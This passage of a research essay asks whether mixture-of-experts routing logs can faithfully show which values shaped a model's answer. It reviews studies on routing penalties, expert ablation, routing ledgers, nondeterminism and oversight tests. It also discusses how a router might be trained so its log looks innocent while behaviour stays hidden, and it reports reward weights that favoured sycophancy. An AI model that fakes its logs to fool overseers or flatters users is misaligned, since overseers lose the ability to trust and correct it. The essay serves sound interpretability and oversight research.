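
- *Sparsity:* H(π) / log K, averaged over prompts. H(π) = −Σ π_k log π_k is the entropy of a prompt's weights. The penalty is 1 when all experts have equal weight and 0 when one expert has all of it.
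- *Balance:* −H(average π) / log K, where the average covers a batch of prompts. Minimising this spreads the batch as a whole over all the experts.
- *Diversity:* the average of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)² over all pairs of experts. It is high when two experts' score differences rise and fall together, or move in exactly opposite ways.

The sparsity and balance penalties can both be minimized at once, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose there are two experts and two prompts. If each prompt gives all its weight to a different expert, both penalties are as low as possible. Splitting each prompt's weight equally between the experts keeps the balance penalty low but makes the sparsity penalty high, and sending both prompts to the same expert does the opposite.

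### What the added terms change

Wang and colleagues trained models with five experts on questions and answers from Reddit, without giving them the name of the forum each question came from. The forums fall into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They then labeled each expert with the most common category among the prompts where it received the highest weights.

| | Conventional training | With the three terms |
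|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy (1 = equal weights) | 0.996 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts' score differences | 0.594 | 0.010 |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert specialisation | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy on preference pairs | 72.9% | 70.2% |

*Purity* is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its labelled category. *Specialisation* is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on the same category.

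The conventionally trained router gave every expert almost the same weight, whatever the prompt, so a log of those weights could explain very little. An entropy of 0.157 corresponds to roughly 94% of the weight on one expert, 5% on another and 1% on a third. For example, the expert for professional questions received 98.9% of the weight on a question from a condo owner whose neighbours kept calling the police.

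Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, which was enough to cancel the benefit of having several experts, since a reward model with a single score reached 70.7%.

Further runs with different penalty strengths show how easily the weights can mislead. With the sparsity and balance terms but no diversity term, routing was even more decisive, with an entropy of 0.087. But the experts' score differences had a correlation of 0.78 and their specialisation was only 0.06 points, so the router was choosing between experts that were almost interchangeable. Purity can also mislead, since the highest purity in these runs, 92%, came from a model that sent nearly every prompt to the same expert.

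### The highest weight and the best expert

If the router sent each question to the expert best able to judge it, the highest weight would at least identify that expert. In a model that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, the router did this for cooking and fiction questions but not for academic and professional ones, which made up two-thirds of the test set.

On academic questions, the expert with the largest average weight (36%) chose the preferred response 65.8% of the time, while the expert that dominated fiction had an average weight of 24% but did so 69.5% of the time. The fiction expert was also slightly better than the "professional" expert on professional questions, though that gap of 1.3 points is small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues blame the model's loss of accuracy mainly on this mismatch, and suggest that the two categories are too broad for the router to handle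 well.

Honesty and kindness matter in a far wider range of prompts than either category. If a router has trouble matching academic questions to the right expert, there is little reason to expect it to do better with questions where honesty matters.

### Changing the weights

Wang and colleagues also changed the weights to see whether the reward model's preferences would change to match. They used a dataset in which the better response depends on which of 40 attributes the user cares about, such as clarity or creativity. They stated the attribute in each training prompt but left it out of the test prompts, so only the change in weights could move the model towards it.

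For each of the 17 attributes with more than 50 test examples, the researchers picked the expert whose highest-weighted prompts most often involved that attribute. They removed this expert and noted which pairs the model got wrong. They then gave the expert a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, shrinking the other experts' weights to fit, and measured how many of the wrong choices became right, which is called the desired flip rate.

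The rate rose steadily with the weight and exceeded 60% at full weight. It averaged 4.2 points higher than the rate for the strongest alternative tested. Few correct choices became wrong.

Giving one expert full weight removes the influence of the other nine, so the test compares that expert's choices with those of the rest. An expert that picked responses at random would correct half of the errors, so correcting 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance. But random picks would also turn half of the correct choices into errors, which the chosen experts mostly avoided.

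Giving randomly chosen experts more weight also shifted the model's preferences substantially, because training had made the experts different from each other. So if someone gives an "empathy" expert more weight and the reward model's choices change, that alone is weak evidence that the label is accurate. The better evidence is that experts picked by attribute moved more choices in the intended direction than random ones did.

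In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the experts of a model trained on general preference data and retrained only its router, using 50 examples of a desired attribute. Average accuracy on seven attributes rose from 46% to 72%, while a model with conventionally trained experts gained about 10 points. Distinct experts are evidently useful for adapting a reward model.

The labels explain these adaptations less well. For "innovativeness", the largest increase in weight went to an expert labelled as handling questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise. This match seems strained, though Wang and colleagues consider such matches plausible. The label describes the prompts the expert receives, but the adaptation depends on which responses the expert prefers.

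### Well described but barely specialised

The model trained on general preference data had 20 experts. A language model described each one from the 20 prompts that gave it the highest weights. *Fidelity* is the correlation between an expert's weights on other prompts and a judge's decisions about whether those prompts fit the description. For *specialisation*, Wang and colleagues compared each expert with the average expert on the 10% of prompts that gave it the most weight. Some of the results:

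| Prompts the expert receives | Fidelity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive mathematics | 0.42 | 32.0 |
| Legal or procedural advice | 0.33 | 24.3 |
| Software engineering advice | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| Questions with a factual error or impossible premise | 0.30 | 3.9 |
| Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit requests | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Average of all 20 experts | 0.38 | 15.1 |

The expert for harmful requests ties for the best description, but its judgement on those requests was only slightly more accurate than the average expert's. A high weight on it is good evidence that the user asked for something harmful, but poor evidence that this expert was needed to pick the safer response, since others would have picked correctly almost as often. Two more experts also received harmful requests, with specialisation scores of 6.8 and 8.0, so the weight on any one of the three wouldn't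 measure how much safety influenced the choice.

Conversely, the software expert was much better than average on the prompts it received, but its description fitted them so badly that the correlation was negative. Description quality and specialisation are separate properties, so an overseer who checks only one could be wrong about the other.

The experts for harmful requests and false premises, which are the most related to values, were among the least specialised. The most specialised experts handled mathematics and other well-defined tasks.

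### Measuring what an expert added to a choice

As in ArmoRM, both responses in a pair get the same weights. *Beyond Routing Weights* therefore proposes to describe each expert by its contribution contrast:

Δc_k = π_k(x) [r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)]

An expert's contrast is its weight multiplied by its score difference. A positive contrast means the expert favoured the chosen response, and all the experts' contrasts add up exactly to the difference between the two rewards. The subtraction also removes an arbitrary baseline. If an expert gives every response to a prompt 5 extra points, its weighted score looks large, but the 5 points cancel in the contrast.

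The study compares ways of picking the pairs that best represent an expert. All of them use the same 20-expert model, trained on Reddit data with the three penalties applied to contribution contrasts instead of routing weights. The results are averages over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 10% of pairs:

| Pairs picked by | Expert agreed with the full model | Removing the expert reversed the choice |
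|---|---|---|
| Highest routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Largest score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Largest contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% |

The agreement figures are evidence against the faithfulness of routing weights. In about 22% of the pairs where an expert's weight was highest, that expert preferred the response that the full model scored lower, so it would be a mistake to credit the expert with the model's choice.

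These results are weaker evidence for the new method than they seem. An expert's contrast is part of the total, so a very large contrast tends to move the total in the same direction. High agreement also doesn't require distinct experts. In a version without the three penalties, agreement was 99.8%, but removing an expert reversed only 0.02% of choices because the experts had all learned nearly the same thing.

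In the removal results, pairs picked by routing weight did slightly better than pairs picked by contribution contrast, but a difference of 0.4 points in one model is too small to matter. With either method, the model made the same choice without the expert in more than 91% of the pairs. This looks like the overdetermination problem described earlier, where the other experts are enough to produce the same verdict.

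Under the formula, removing an expert reverses the choice only if its contrast has the same sign as the whole difference between the two rewards and is larger, so a large contrast doesn't guarantee a reversal. Suppose that three experts favour a blunt answer about the business plan over a gentle one by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Without the first expert, the blunt answer still wins by 0.9. If instead there are two experts, and the first favours the blunt answer by 0.3 while the second favours the gentle one by 0.2, the blunt answer wins by only 0.1. Removing the first expert then reverses the result, even though its contrast is half that of the first expert in the earlier case.

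Rescaling the remaining weights after a removal wouldn't change the choice, because it multiplies both rewards by the same number.

### How many experts?

*Beyond Routing Weights* also compares models trained with the penalties on routing weights, as in the earlier study, with models trained with the penalties on contribution contrasts. Each row of the table has a different number of experts, and the pairs come from the measure that the model's penalties targeted:

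| Experts | Routing weights: agreement | Reversals | Contribution contrasts: agreement | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.1% | 26.7% | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 11.1% | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 57.6% | 1.3% | 93.4% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 59.1% | 1.0% | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 58.4% | 2.2% | 86.1% | 3.1% |

With five experts, training for sparse and distinct routing worked fairly well. An expert usually agreed with the model on the pairs where its weight was highest, and the model's choice depended on that expert in about a quarter of those pairs. With 20 or more experts, agreement was only slightly better than chance.

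Factors other than the number of experts also matter. In a 20-expert model trained on the general preference data, agreement was 87.9%. With a different underlying model and 20 experts on Reddit data, removing experts reversed 9.7% of choices when the penalties applied to routing weights and 7.9% when they applied to contrasts. The removal results vary so much between settings that neither method is clearly better at finding the experts a choice depended on.

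The low agreement may come from a difference between training and use. Training averages the experts' probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a score difference of 10 counts for hardly more than a difference of 5. The final reward averages the scores, so a difference of 10 counts for twice as much as a difference of 5. An expert with a small weight but very large scores can therefore affect the reward more than an expert with a large weight.

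The labels based on contrasts at least describe how an expert judges responses. One expert in the Reddit model favours "blunt, decisive guidance" over hedged or meandering replies to people who ask for advice. If this expert had the largest contrast for the business-plan answer, an overseer could reasonably say that the reward model scored the answer highly partly for its bluntness. Bluntness still isn't the same as honesty, since "this plan can't fail" is blunt and decisive too. The experts also weren't fully distinct. In the model trained on general preference data, three of the 20 have identical labels about following format instructions.

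### When researchers know the hidden cause

Real preference data don't show the true reason for each choice. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. A computer picks one of 32 hidden causes. The chosen cause makes certain bits likely to be on in a 256-bit input and others likely to be on in a 128-bit target. The model gets only the input and has to predict the target, so it needs to infer the cause.

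The experiment compared a standard MoE model with one that uses "wide experts". Both models had 32 experts and selected four for each example. A standard expert can change all 128 numbers in the residual stream, while a wide expert can change only its own four numbers.

The two models predicted the target equally well. Their routing was also about equally informative, with the selected experts providing an average of 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard model and 3.01 in the wide one, out of a possible 3.47. But when Mankash and colleagues set a group of four numbers to zero, predictions got worse for a narrower range of causes in the wide model. Routing can therefore be equally informative about the cause in two models even when ablation has more selective effects in one of them.

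The comparison doesn't show the effect of removing a standard expert. In the standard model, the four numbers contain a little of every selected expert's output. Even in the wide model, they include information the model wrote there before the first expert ran.

In a related task with 16 groups of inputs, a wide model reproduced 97.3% of inputs perfectly, although its routing carried almost no information about the group (0.009 nats out of a possible 2.77). A weak load-balancing penalty raised that information to 1.56 nats and barely changed accuracy (97.4%). A stronger penalty reduced both. So a model can do a task well even when its routing log contains almost no information about the distinction that matters, and a small change in training can make the log much more informative with little effect on performance.

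Mankash and colleagues also trained small language models in which each wide expert writes a single number. Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicted "degrees" with a probability of 71.5%. Four of the active experts already had labels related to numbers and measurement. Removing all four lowered the probability to 67.0%. It also affected the raw score for "degrees" far more than removing almost any of 1,000 random groups did, so the labels identified experts that influenced the prediction. However, the researchers had chosen this example from a larger set, and the model still predicted "degrees" without the four experts.

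The models with separate outputs also predicted their training text less well than standard MoE models trained on the same text, with a loss of 2.42 nats compared with 2.22.

### From a reward score to a trained response

A complete log of weights and scores can faithfully explain why a reward model preferred a blunt answer, but not why another model trained on such rewards wrote it.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes how rewards enter training. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more likely in proportion to the reward:

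change in parameters ∝ r(x, y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

Here ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. The update uses only the total reward, so how the reward model divided that total between its experts has no effect. If one answer earns 0.7 mostly for honesty and an identical answer earns 0.7 mostly for its tone, the language model learns the same thing from both.

The update also applies to the whole response, so if the honest answers in training tend to be short, the model may learn to give short answers. What it learns depends on what the highly rewarded responses had in common, and the reward model's weights don't show that.

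Training may also barely change the model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) created pairs of responses on topics such as immigration, with one response in favour and the other against. They trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the supportive responses marked as preferred, and another with the labels reversed. With PPO, a common method that first trains a reward model on the pairs, the probability of a supportive stance on immigration changed by 0.00 for one version and −0.02 for the other. If the two reward models had been MoE models, their logs might have shown opposite priorities even though the two language models gave nearly the same answers.

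Bhatia and colleagues think this is probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. The algorithm mattered too. When the supportive responses were preferred, two methods that learn from the same pairs without a separate reward model raised the probability by 0.53 and 0.15. In their experiments, most of a model's values came from supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which it learns to imitate example responses.

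Wang and colleagues directly tested whether changing the reward changes the responses. They adapted their reward model to favour creativity and used it to train a small Llama model. A judge compared its responses to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the unadapted reward, and found the new ones more creative in 53.0% of cases and less creative in 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. Each gap is 15 responses, which could easily be chance. Yet the adaptation had raised the reward model's accuracy on creativity by more than 30 points.

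There is also evidence that reward weights can shape responses predictably. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of these scores as a reward. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring of several candidate responses to each prompt, and fine-tuned three models on the selected responses.

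Putting more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, even on topics they hadn't trained on. Putting more weight on fulfilling requests made them more helpful, but also more harmful. For one model, the weights estimated from its own preferences rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this because sycophancy had its own weight. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models less sensitive to whether a user said they liked a text.

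These results are consistent with those of Bhatia and colleagues, because the training was supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, the kind that changed values most in *Value Drifts*. Gaebler and colleagues leave open what would happen if the model kept generating new responses and learning from the rewards for them, since stronger optimisation might exploit flaws in the scores. They also warn that behaviours missing from the criteria aren't directly controlled. Some side effects appeared even among the behaviours they measured. For example, rewarding helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal.

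Gaebler and colleagues could attribute changes in behaviour to the weights because they trained several models that differed only in the reward. For the business plan, a developer would have to train another model with less reward for honesty, then ask both models the same question many times. If the second model gave softer verdicts, the reward for honesty had influenced the first model's answers.

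## What does an accurate routing log still leave out?

Suppose the log for the business-plan answer is complete and correct. It shows that the honesty expert ran with a weight of 0.8 on the token "lose", but not why the router assigned that weight. The cause may lie many layers earlier.

### Why the router chose an expert

A router scores experts from the token's vector, which by the middle of a model mixes contributions from attention and every earlier layer. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, changed the design so that anyone can read part of this history. In their scratchpad-augmented MoE, each token has a second vector of 128 numbers, called the routing state. Routers read the state, but experts don't. The state starts at zero, and after each MoE layer a small learned component adds an update, called a write. The model clips each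 number in the state to between −5 and 5.

The router scores the experts using both vectors:

scores = W_x x + W_s s

Here x is the ordinary vector, s is the state, and W_x and W_s are learned matrices. Selection depends on margins, the differences between experts' scores. If w_a and w_b are the rows of W_s for experts a and b, the state's part of the margin between them is (w_a − w_b) · s. The state at layer L is the sum of all earlier changes to it, so this part splits exactly into one term per earlier layer:

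(w_a − w_b) · s_L = Σ (w_a − w_b) · Δs_ℓ, over the layers ℓ before L

Javat and Kazakov call this list of terms the routing ledger. Δs_ℓ is the change that remains after clipping, so the terms still add up when clipping occurs.

Suppose the honesty expert beats the kindness expert by 0.6 at layer 10. The ledger might show that the writes at layers 2, 5 and 8 contributed +0.9, −0.2 and +0.3, for a total of +1.0 from the state. The ordinary vector must then have contributed −0.4, which the ledger doesn't break down. The ledger also doesn't show what the write at layer 2 represented, which could be the user's request for a frank opinion or just the word "plan".

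To test the design, Javat and Kazakov converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma 270M, into MoE models with about 1.4 billion parameters each. Every layer has a shared expert and 16 routed experts, two of which run per token. They trained each version three times, on about 31 billion tokens per run. The state added less than 1% to the computation and hardly changed perplexity.

The trained routers relied heavily on the state. When Javat and Kazakov removed its contribution to a router's scores and left everything else alone, at least one of the two selected experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 69.9% in the Gemma models. The test didn't run the rest of the model with the new selection, so it doesn't show whether the state affects the text.

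Writes before the most recent one also made up more than 90% of the ledger's total contribution, ignoring signs. Even so, the ordinary vector held much the same information as the state. A classifier that read 128 numbers derived from the vector predicted the top expert at later layers with 83% to 84% accuracy, compared with 81% (SmolLM2) and 77% (Gemma) for one that read the state.

Javat and Kazakov write that the ledger is "not a complete causal explanation of routing". One reason is that it leaves out the ordinary vector. Another is that a write's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. They removed writes one at a time, reran the rest of the model, and measured how much the later margin changed. The table shows how well three scores predicted the size of that change, as rank correlations from one training run:

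| Score | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the write | 0.187 | 0.341 |
| Contribution in the ledger | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Gradient × write | 0.769 | 0.890 |

The ledger counts only a write's direct effect on the later router, through the state. But removing the write at layer 2 also changes the scores at layers 3 to 9. Those layers may weight their experts differently, which changes the ordinary vector and later writes. In the example, the write contributed +0.9 directly, but if its indirect effects came to −0.7, removing it would lower the margin by only 0.2. The gradient measures how the margin responds to a small change in the write along both direct and indirect paths, so it better predicts the effect of removing it.

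Even the writes with the largest ledger entries had little effect on the output. Removing one changed the model's next-token prediction by a KL divergence (0 means identical predictions) of 0.0016 in the SmolLM2 models and 0.0162 in the Gemma models. An overseer may not need the special design. Javat and Kazakov used an existing method to trace router scores in ordinary MoE models back to earlier components. The method's scores had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the effects of removal, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the table because the method removes different things.

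### What the rest of the model adds

A full explanation of the routing would still cover only the routed experts. In a standard transformer with MoE layers, the vector that determines the next token is a sum:

final vector = initial vector + Σ (attention + shared expert + Σ g_i E_i), over all layers

The log contains only the weights g_i. Suppose that, counting direct effects only, attention pushes the business-plan answer towards bluntness by 1.5, the shared experts push it the same way by 0.4, and the routed experts push it towards gentleness by 0.3. The net effect is 1.6 towards bluntness. A reader who sees a weight of 0.8 on an honesty expert would credit the routed experts with the bluntness, although together they made the answer gentler.

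Some evidence suggests that attention affects honesty. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and collect different information from the text. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that respond to honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and three features of style. For honesty, they gave each model questions with true or false answers and trained a probe on each head's output to tell the true answers from the false ones. They then suppressed the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes, and another language model judged whether the new answers were honest. For comparison, they suppressed five random sets, each with the same number of heads.

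| Model | Honest answers, unchanged model | Random heads suppressed (average) | Honesty heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 61% | 40% | 14% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 52% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68% | 51% | 34% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 62% | 54% | 37% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 56% | 48% | 26% |

Suppressing the honesty heads did more damage than suppressing random ones in all six models. For harmlessness, the difference wasn't statistically significant in two of the six. Strengthening the honesty heads, by pushing their outputs in the direction typical of true answers, raised the share of honest answers by 3 to 7 percentage points in the three larger models.

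It is less clear that these heads are specific to honesty. Suppressing the heads for any one of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness also harmed the other two values, because the sets of heads overlap. The published instructions for the judge include the answer but not the question, so the judge may have marked some garbled answers as dishonest. To check for general damage, Xueqi Ma and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text. For Llama3.1-8B, it was 10.14 whether they suppressed value heads, random heads or none. This is surprising because suppressing random heads cut the model's honest answers by a third, so the check isn't very reassuring. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish causation.

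All six models are dense, so the study doesn't show that MoE models have such heads. Some probably do, because MoE designs usually leave attention unchanged. In three MoE models, Marbut and colleagues found signs that part of what produces refusals bypasses the experts, and that this part may be larger when the developer's instructions mention safety. Attention might similarly carry an instruction to be frank from the start of the conversation to the word "lose" without much change in which experts run.

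### Would the same question produce the same log?

An overseer who reruns the model to test a smaller weight on honesty also faces the problem that the routing may change even if nobody deliberately alters anything.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Such errors are normally tiny, but they can change which expert runs when two are almost tied for the last available slot.

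In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's routers select different experts when the same text is run through two different programs. Developers commonly use one program to generate text and another for training. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, the generation program, then passed the same text through Megatron, the training program. The routers selected different experts in about 10% of cases, counting each token at each layer separately. For 94% of tokens, the selection differed in at least one layer.

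Most of these differences had little effect on the predictions. The average KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. But cases where one program gave a token more than twice the probability the other did were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one. If a word like "lose" is one of those tokens, a rerun in different software could produce a different verdict.

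This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. If the two programs select different experts, training adjusts experts that didn't produce the answer. To prevent this, Wenhan Ma and colleagues record which experts ran during generation and make the training program use the same ones. This technique, called rollout routing replay, reduced the divergence to 0.00075. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls router replay the most important MoE-specific change for keeping this kind of training stable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that replay may introduce bias, because it changes the model that training is optimising.

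Some developers therefore already keep routing logs for replay, which stores only the list of selected experts. The training program recomputes their weights from its own scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that stores one 32-bit integer for each selected expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight experts in each of 48 layers, that comes to about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 460 kilobytes for 300 tokens. Storing the weights at the same precision would double this.

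**Other users' requests.** Routing can also vary when the same program runs the same prompt again. A server usually processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. In a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, Horace He names varying batch size as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even without random sampling, according to Willison (2025). An answer's routing log can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

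It isn't clear whether MoE models are much more sensitive to batching than dense ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt in five different batches. At first, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two different answers and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four. When the test was repeated five times, the numbers fell to one and two. Developers can make the result independent of the batch, but this can reduce how much text a server can generate. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% with Llama-3 models.

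A routing log leaves out the order in which the model adds the experts' outputs, and a different order can change the answer even when the experts, weights and outputs are identical. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adds the outputs of six routed experts at each layer, so there are 720 possible orders. For one token at layer 5, Zhu changed only the order, rounding to 16 bits after every addition.

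The prompt was Chinese for "A friend called yesterday". Swapping the first two experts makes no difference, which leaves 360 distinct cases. In 202 of them, the model continued with a story about layoffs at the friend's company, and in 113 the company was hiring. The remaining 45 fitted neither description. The routing log at the layer where the runs separated was the same in every case.

Zhu chose conditions that made such differences likely. The prompt leaves the story open, whereas the figures in a business plan may leave less room for opposite verdicts. The software Zhu used also normally keeps the running total at 32 bits, and with that setting, changing the order at every layer had no effect on the experts or the text in any of 192 runs. In a wider test of 50 prompts with 16-bit totals, Zhu used the order that changed the layer's output most. The text differed within eight tokens for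 12 prompts and within 32 for 36 prompts. Zhu doesn't estimate how often this happens on real servers.

To reproduce a run, the overseer has to match its number formats, even if more precise ones are available. When Zhu kept the experts' outputs at 32 bits too, instead of rounding them to 16 as the software normally does, 161 of 192 runs produced different text from the original.

Two runs can also differ internally before their text differs. In one of Zhu's runs, adding the same numbers in a different order led a router at layer 3 to replace expert 225 with expert 143. The next four words stayed the same, but the fifth changed, so the sheep were "in the pen" instead of "in the fold". During those four words, the stored results that attention reuses for later tokens can already differ between the runs. Matching text so far therefore doesn't prove that a rerun is in the same state.

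A log that lets someone else reproduce a response would need to include:

- the exact version of the model and of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
- the tokens themselves, including any hidden instructions, because splitting the same text again can give different tokens
- the settings and random draws used to choose each word
- the selected experts and their weights for every token and layer
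- the software, hardware, batch size and number formats, and the order in which the program added the experts' outputs

Exact reproduction is possible under controlled conditions. Zhu ran ten of the altered continuations twice on the same computer with the same settings, and each pair matched for all 64 tokens. If an overseer can't control the conditions this closely, replaying the recorded experts removes one source of variation. *T1* (2026), which describes a training system that uses replay, notes that replay is only as good as the record. Replay also complicates an ablation. If the overseer removes the honesty expert at layer 10 but forces the original experts to run at later layers, the test leaves out any effect the removal would have had on which experts those layers selected.

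### Could a router be trained to look innocent?

A developer could train a model so that its routing log looks harmless while its answers stay the same. The developer might want to hide something, or might penalise logs that look bad without checking whether the behaviour improves. Pruthi and colleagues showed that models can be trained to produce misleading attention weights in this way. Nobody appears to have published a similar demonstration for routers.

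Work on other kinds of explanation suggests taking seriously the possibility that routing weights could mislead. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can alter a classifier so that its explanations match almost any chosen target while its predictions on all the data stay the same. Those explanations come from a separate analysis of the classifier, but routing weights are part of the model's own calculation, so changing them usually changes the output unless something else compensates.

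The theorem by Tran and colleagues largely rules out changing the routing within a single layer that has no shared expert while keeping the layer's output the same on every input. But a misleading model's answers would only need to look the same on the prompts that people actually use.

In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found through experiments that routing depended mostly on a request's topic, and that a model's safety behaviour could change while its routing stayed nearly the same. An overseer who checked the log only for unusual routing could easily have missed the change.

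## What should an overseer establish before relying on routing logs?

How much an overseer needs to establish depends on what the log is for. If the log only helps choose which responses people review, it has to be accurate and contain something that correlates with the problems they are looking for. To say that honesty made the business-plan answer blunt, the overseer needs evidence for five claims, and most of that evidence can't come from the log.

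### Five claims and their tests

The claims get harder to establish from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is a true record | Run the logged text through the model again and compare the routing | The log and the ability to run the model | Nothing else in the log is worth interpreting |
| The expert's label predicts its routing on new data | Use the label to predict where the expert will run in new text, then check | Logs for the new text | The label doesn't describe what the expert handles |
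| The expert's contribution favours this response | Calculate the weight times the output's effect on the response | The parameters and internal activations | The expert had little direct influence, or pushed the other way |
| Removing the expert changes this response more often than removing matched random experts | Rerun the response many times with each expert removed | The ability to run a modified model | There is no evidence that the response depended on this expert in particular |
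| The effect is selective for the value and holds across paraphrases, topics and metrics | Repeat the removal on prompts that separate the value from other things | The same, plus new prompts and people to judge the answers | The expert does something else, such as arithmetic or delivering bad news |

The overseer can check the log without generating the answer again, by feeding the logged tokens through the model in one pass and comparing the routers' choices with those in the log. Rounding causes some disagreement, so the overseer should first measure how often repeated runs of the same model disagree. Much more disagreement than that suggests an edited log, missing instructions or a different version of the model. It also helps to choose which responses to check only after the developer has handed over the logs.

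Someone who has only the log can check that it covers every token and layer, but a forged log could easily pass that check.

The tester should write the label down before looking at the new text, then compare its predictions with a baseline that always predicts that the expert runs. *RouterInterp* showed that labels often do badly on this kind of test.

In a reward model, the contribution contrast shows which response an expert favoured. In a language model, the tester can use the gradient-based estimate instead. An answer can depend on an expert even if the expert's contribution is small or negative, because removing an expert also changes what later layers do. In that case, the overseer could say that the answer depended on the expert, but not that the expert favoured it.

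For the removal test, the random experts should come from the same layer and should have run on the same tokens with similar weights. The tester should also rerun the model with nothing removed, since a few answers may change even then.

Testing across paraphrases and topics matters because routing can follow writing style. The choice of metric also matters because several expert families in Command A+ looked selective by one measure but not by another.

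An overseer with only logs can test whether a label predicts routing and can partly check the record. Both tests measure association, so they can't show that any answer depended on honesty.

### Prompts that separate honesty from bad news

If honesty and kindness lead to the same answer, the answer doesn't show which one shaped it. Cases where values conflict are more useful, but ordinary conversations contain few of them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations. The model identified 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values. The true number of conflicts is probably higher, because the search covered only requests for advice in first messages, but a tester would still need a large random sample of logs to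 find enough cases.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore built a set of 1,501 "value-tension" scenarios. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and independence of action. The values fall into four groups, and values from different groups tend to conflict. For each of 132 pairs of values from different groups, they had language models write about 12 scenarios. Every scenario is a first-person story that ends with an open question and comes with two short replies, one for each value. The instructions required both replies to be about equally defensible.

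In one scenario, an exhausted aunt is looking after the grandmother and insists that she can cope. The eldest cousin wonders whether to propose a shared rota, which would relieve the aunt but might embarrass her.

Three language models then judged whether each scenario asked for advice, whether the two replies conflicted, and whether the wording favoured either side. They also picked the main value in each reply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh dropped a scenario if these values didn't match the ones it was written for, which helps guard against mislabelled examples. However, GPT-5 was one of the writers as well as one of the judges, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

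For each value, they also collected about 137 pairs of replies in which one reply strongly expressed the value and the other didn't. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the pairs are suitable for calculating whether an expert's contribution favours the reply that expresses the value.

The removal test also needs pairs of *prompts* about the same topic in which the value supports different answers. A tester can make them by changing one fact in a scenario. For example, if the aunt were coping well and the rota would only add to her work, caring would mean leaving her alone.

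For the business plan, the tester could simply swap two numbers. In one version, a café would cost $9,000 a month to run and bring in $7,000. In the other, it would cost $7,000 and bring in $9,000. The words and the topic stay the same, but honesty now recommends the opposite verdict. A second change covers what the user hopes to hear, which stands in for a crude form of kindness. The last column gives invented results for an expert labelled "honesty", showing how far it pushes the model towards "drop the plan":

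| The café would | The user hopes to hear | Honesty recommends | Pleasing the user recommends | Expert's push towards "drop it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose money | Go ahead | Drop it | Go ahead | +0.5 |
| Lose money | Drop it | Drop it | Drop it | +0.7 |
| Make money | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | +0.4 |
| Make money | Drop it | Go ahead | Drop it | +0.6 |

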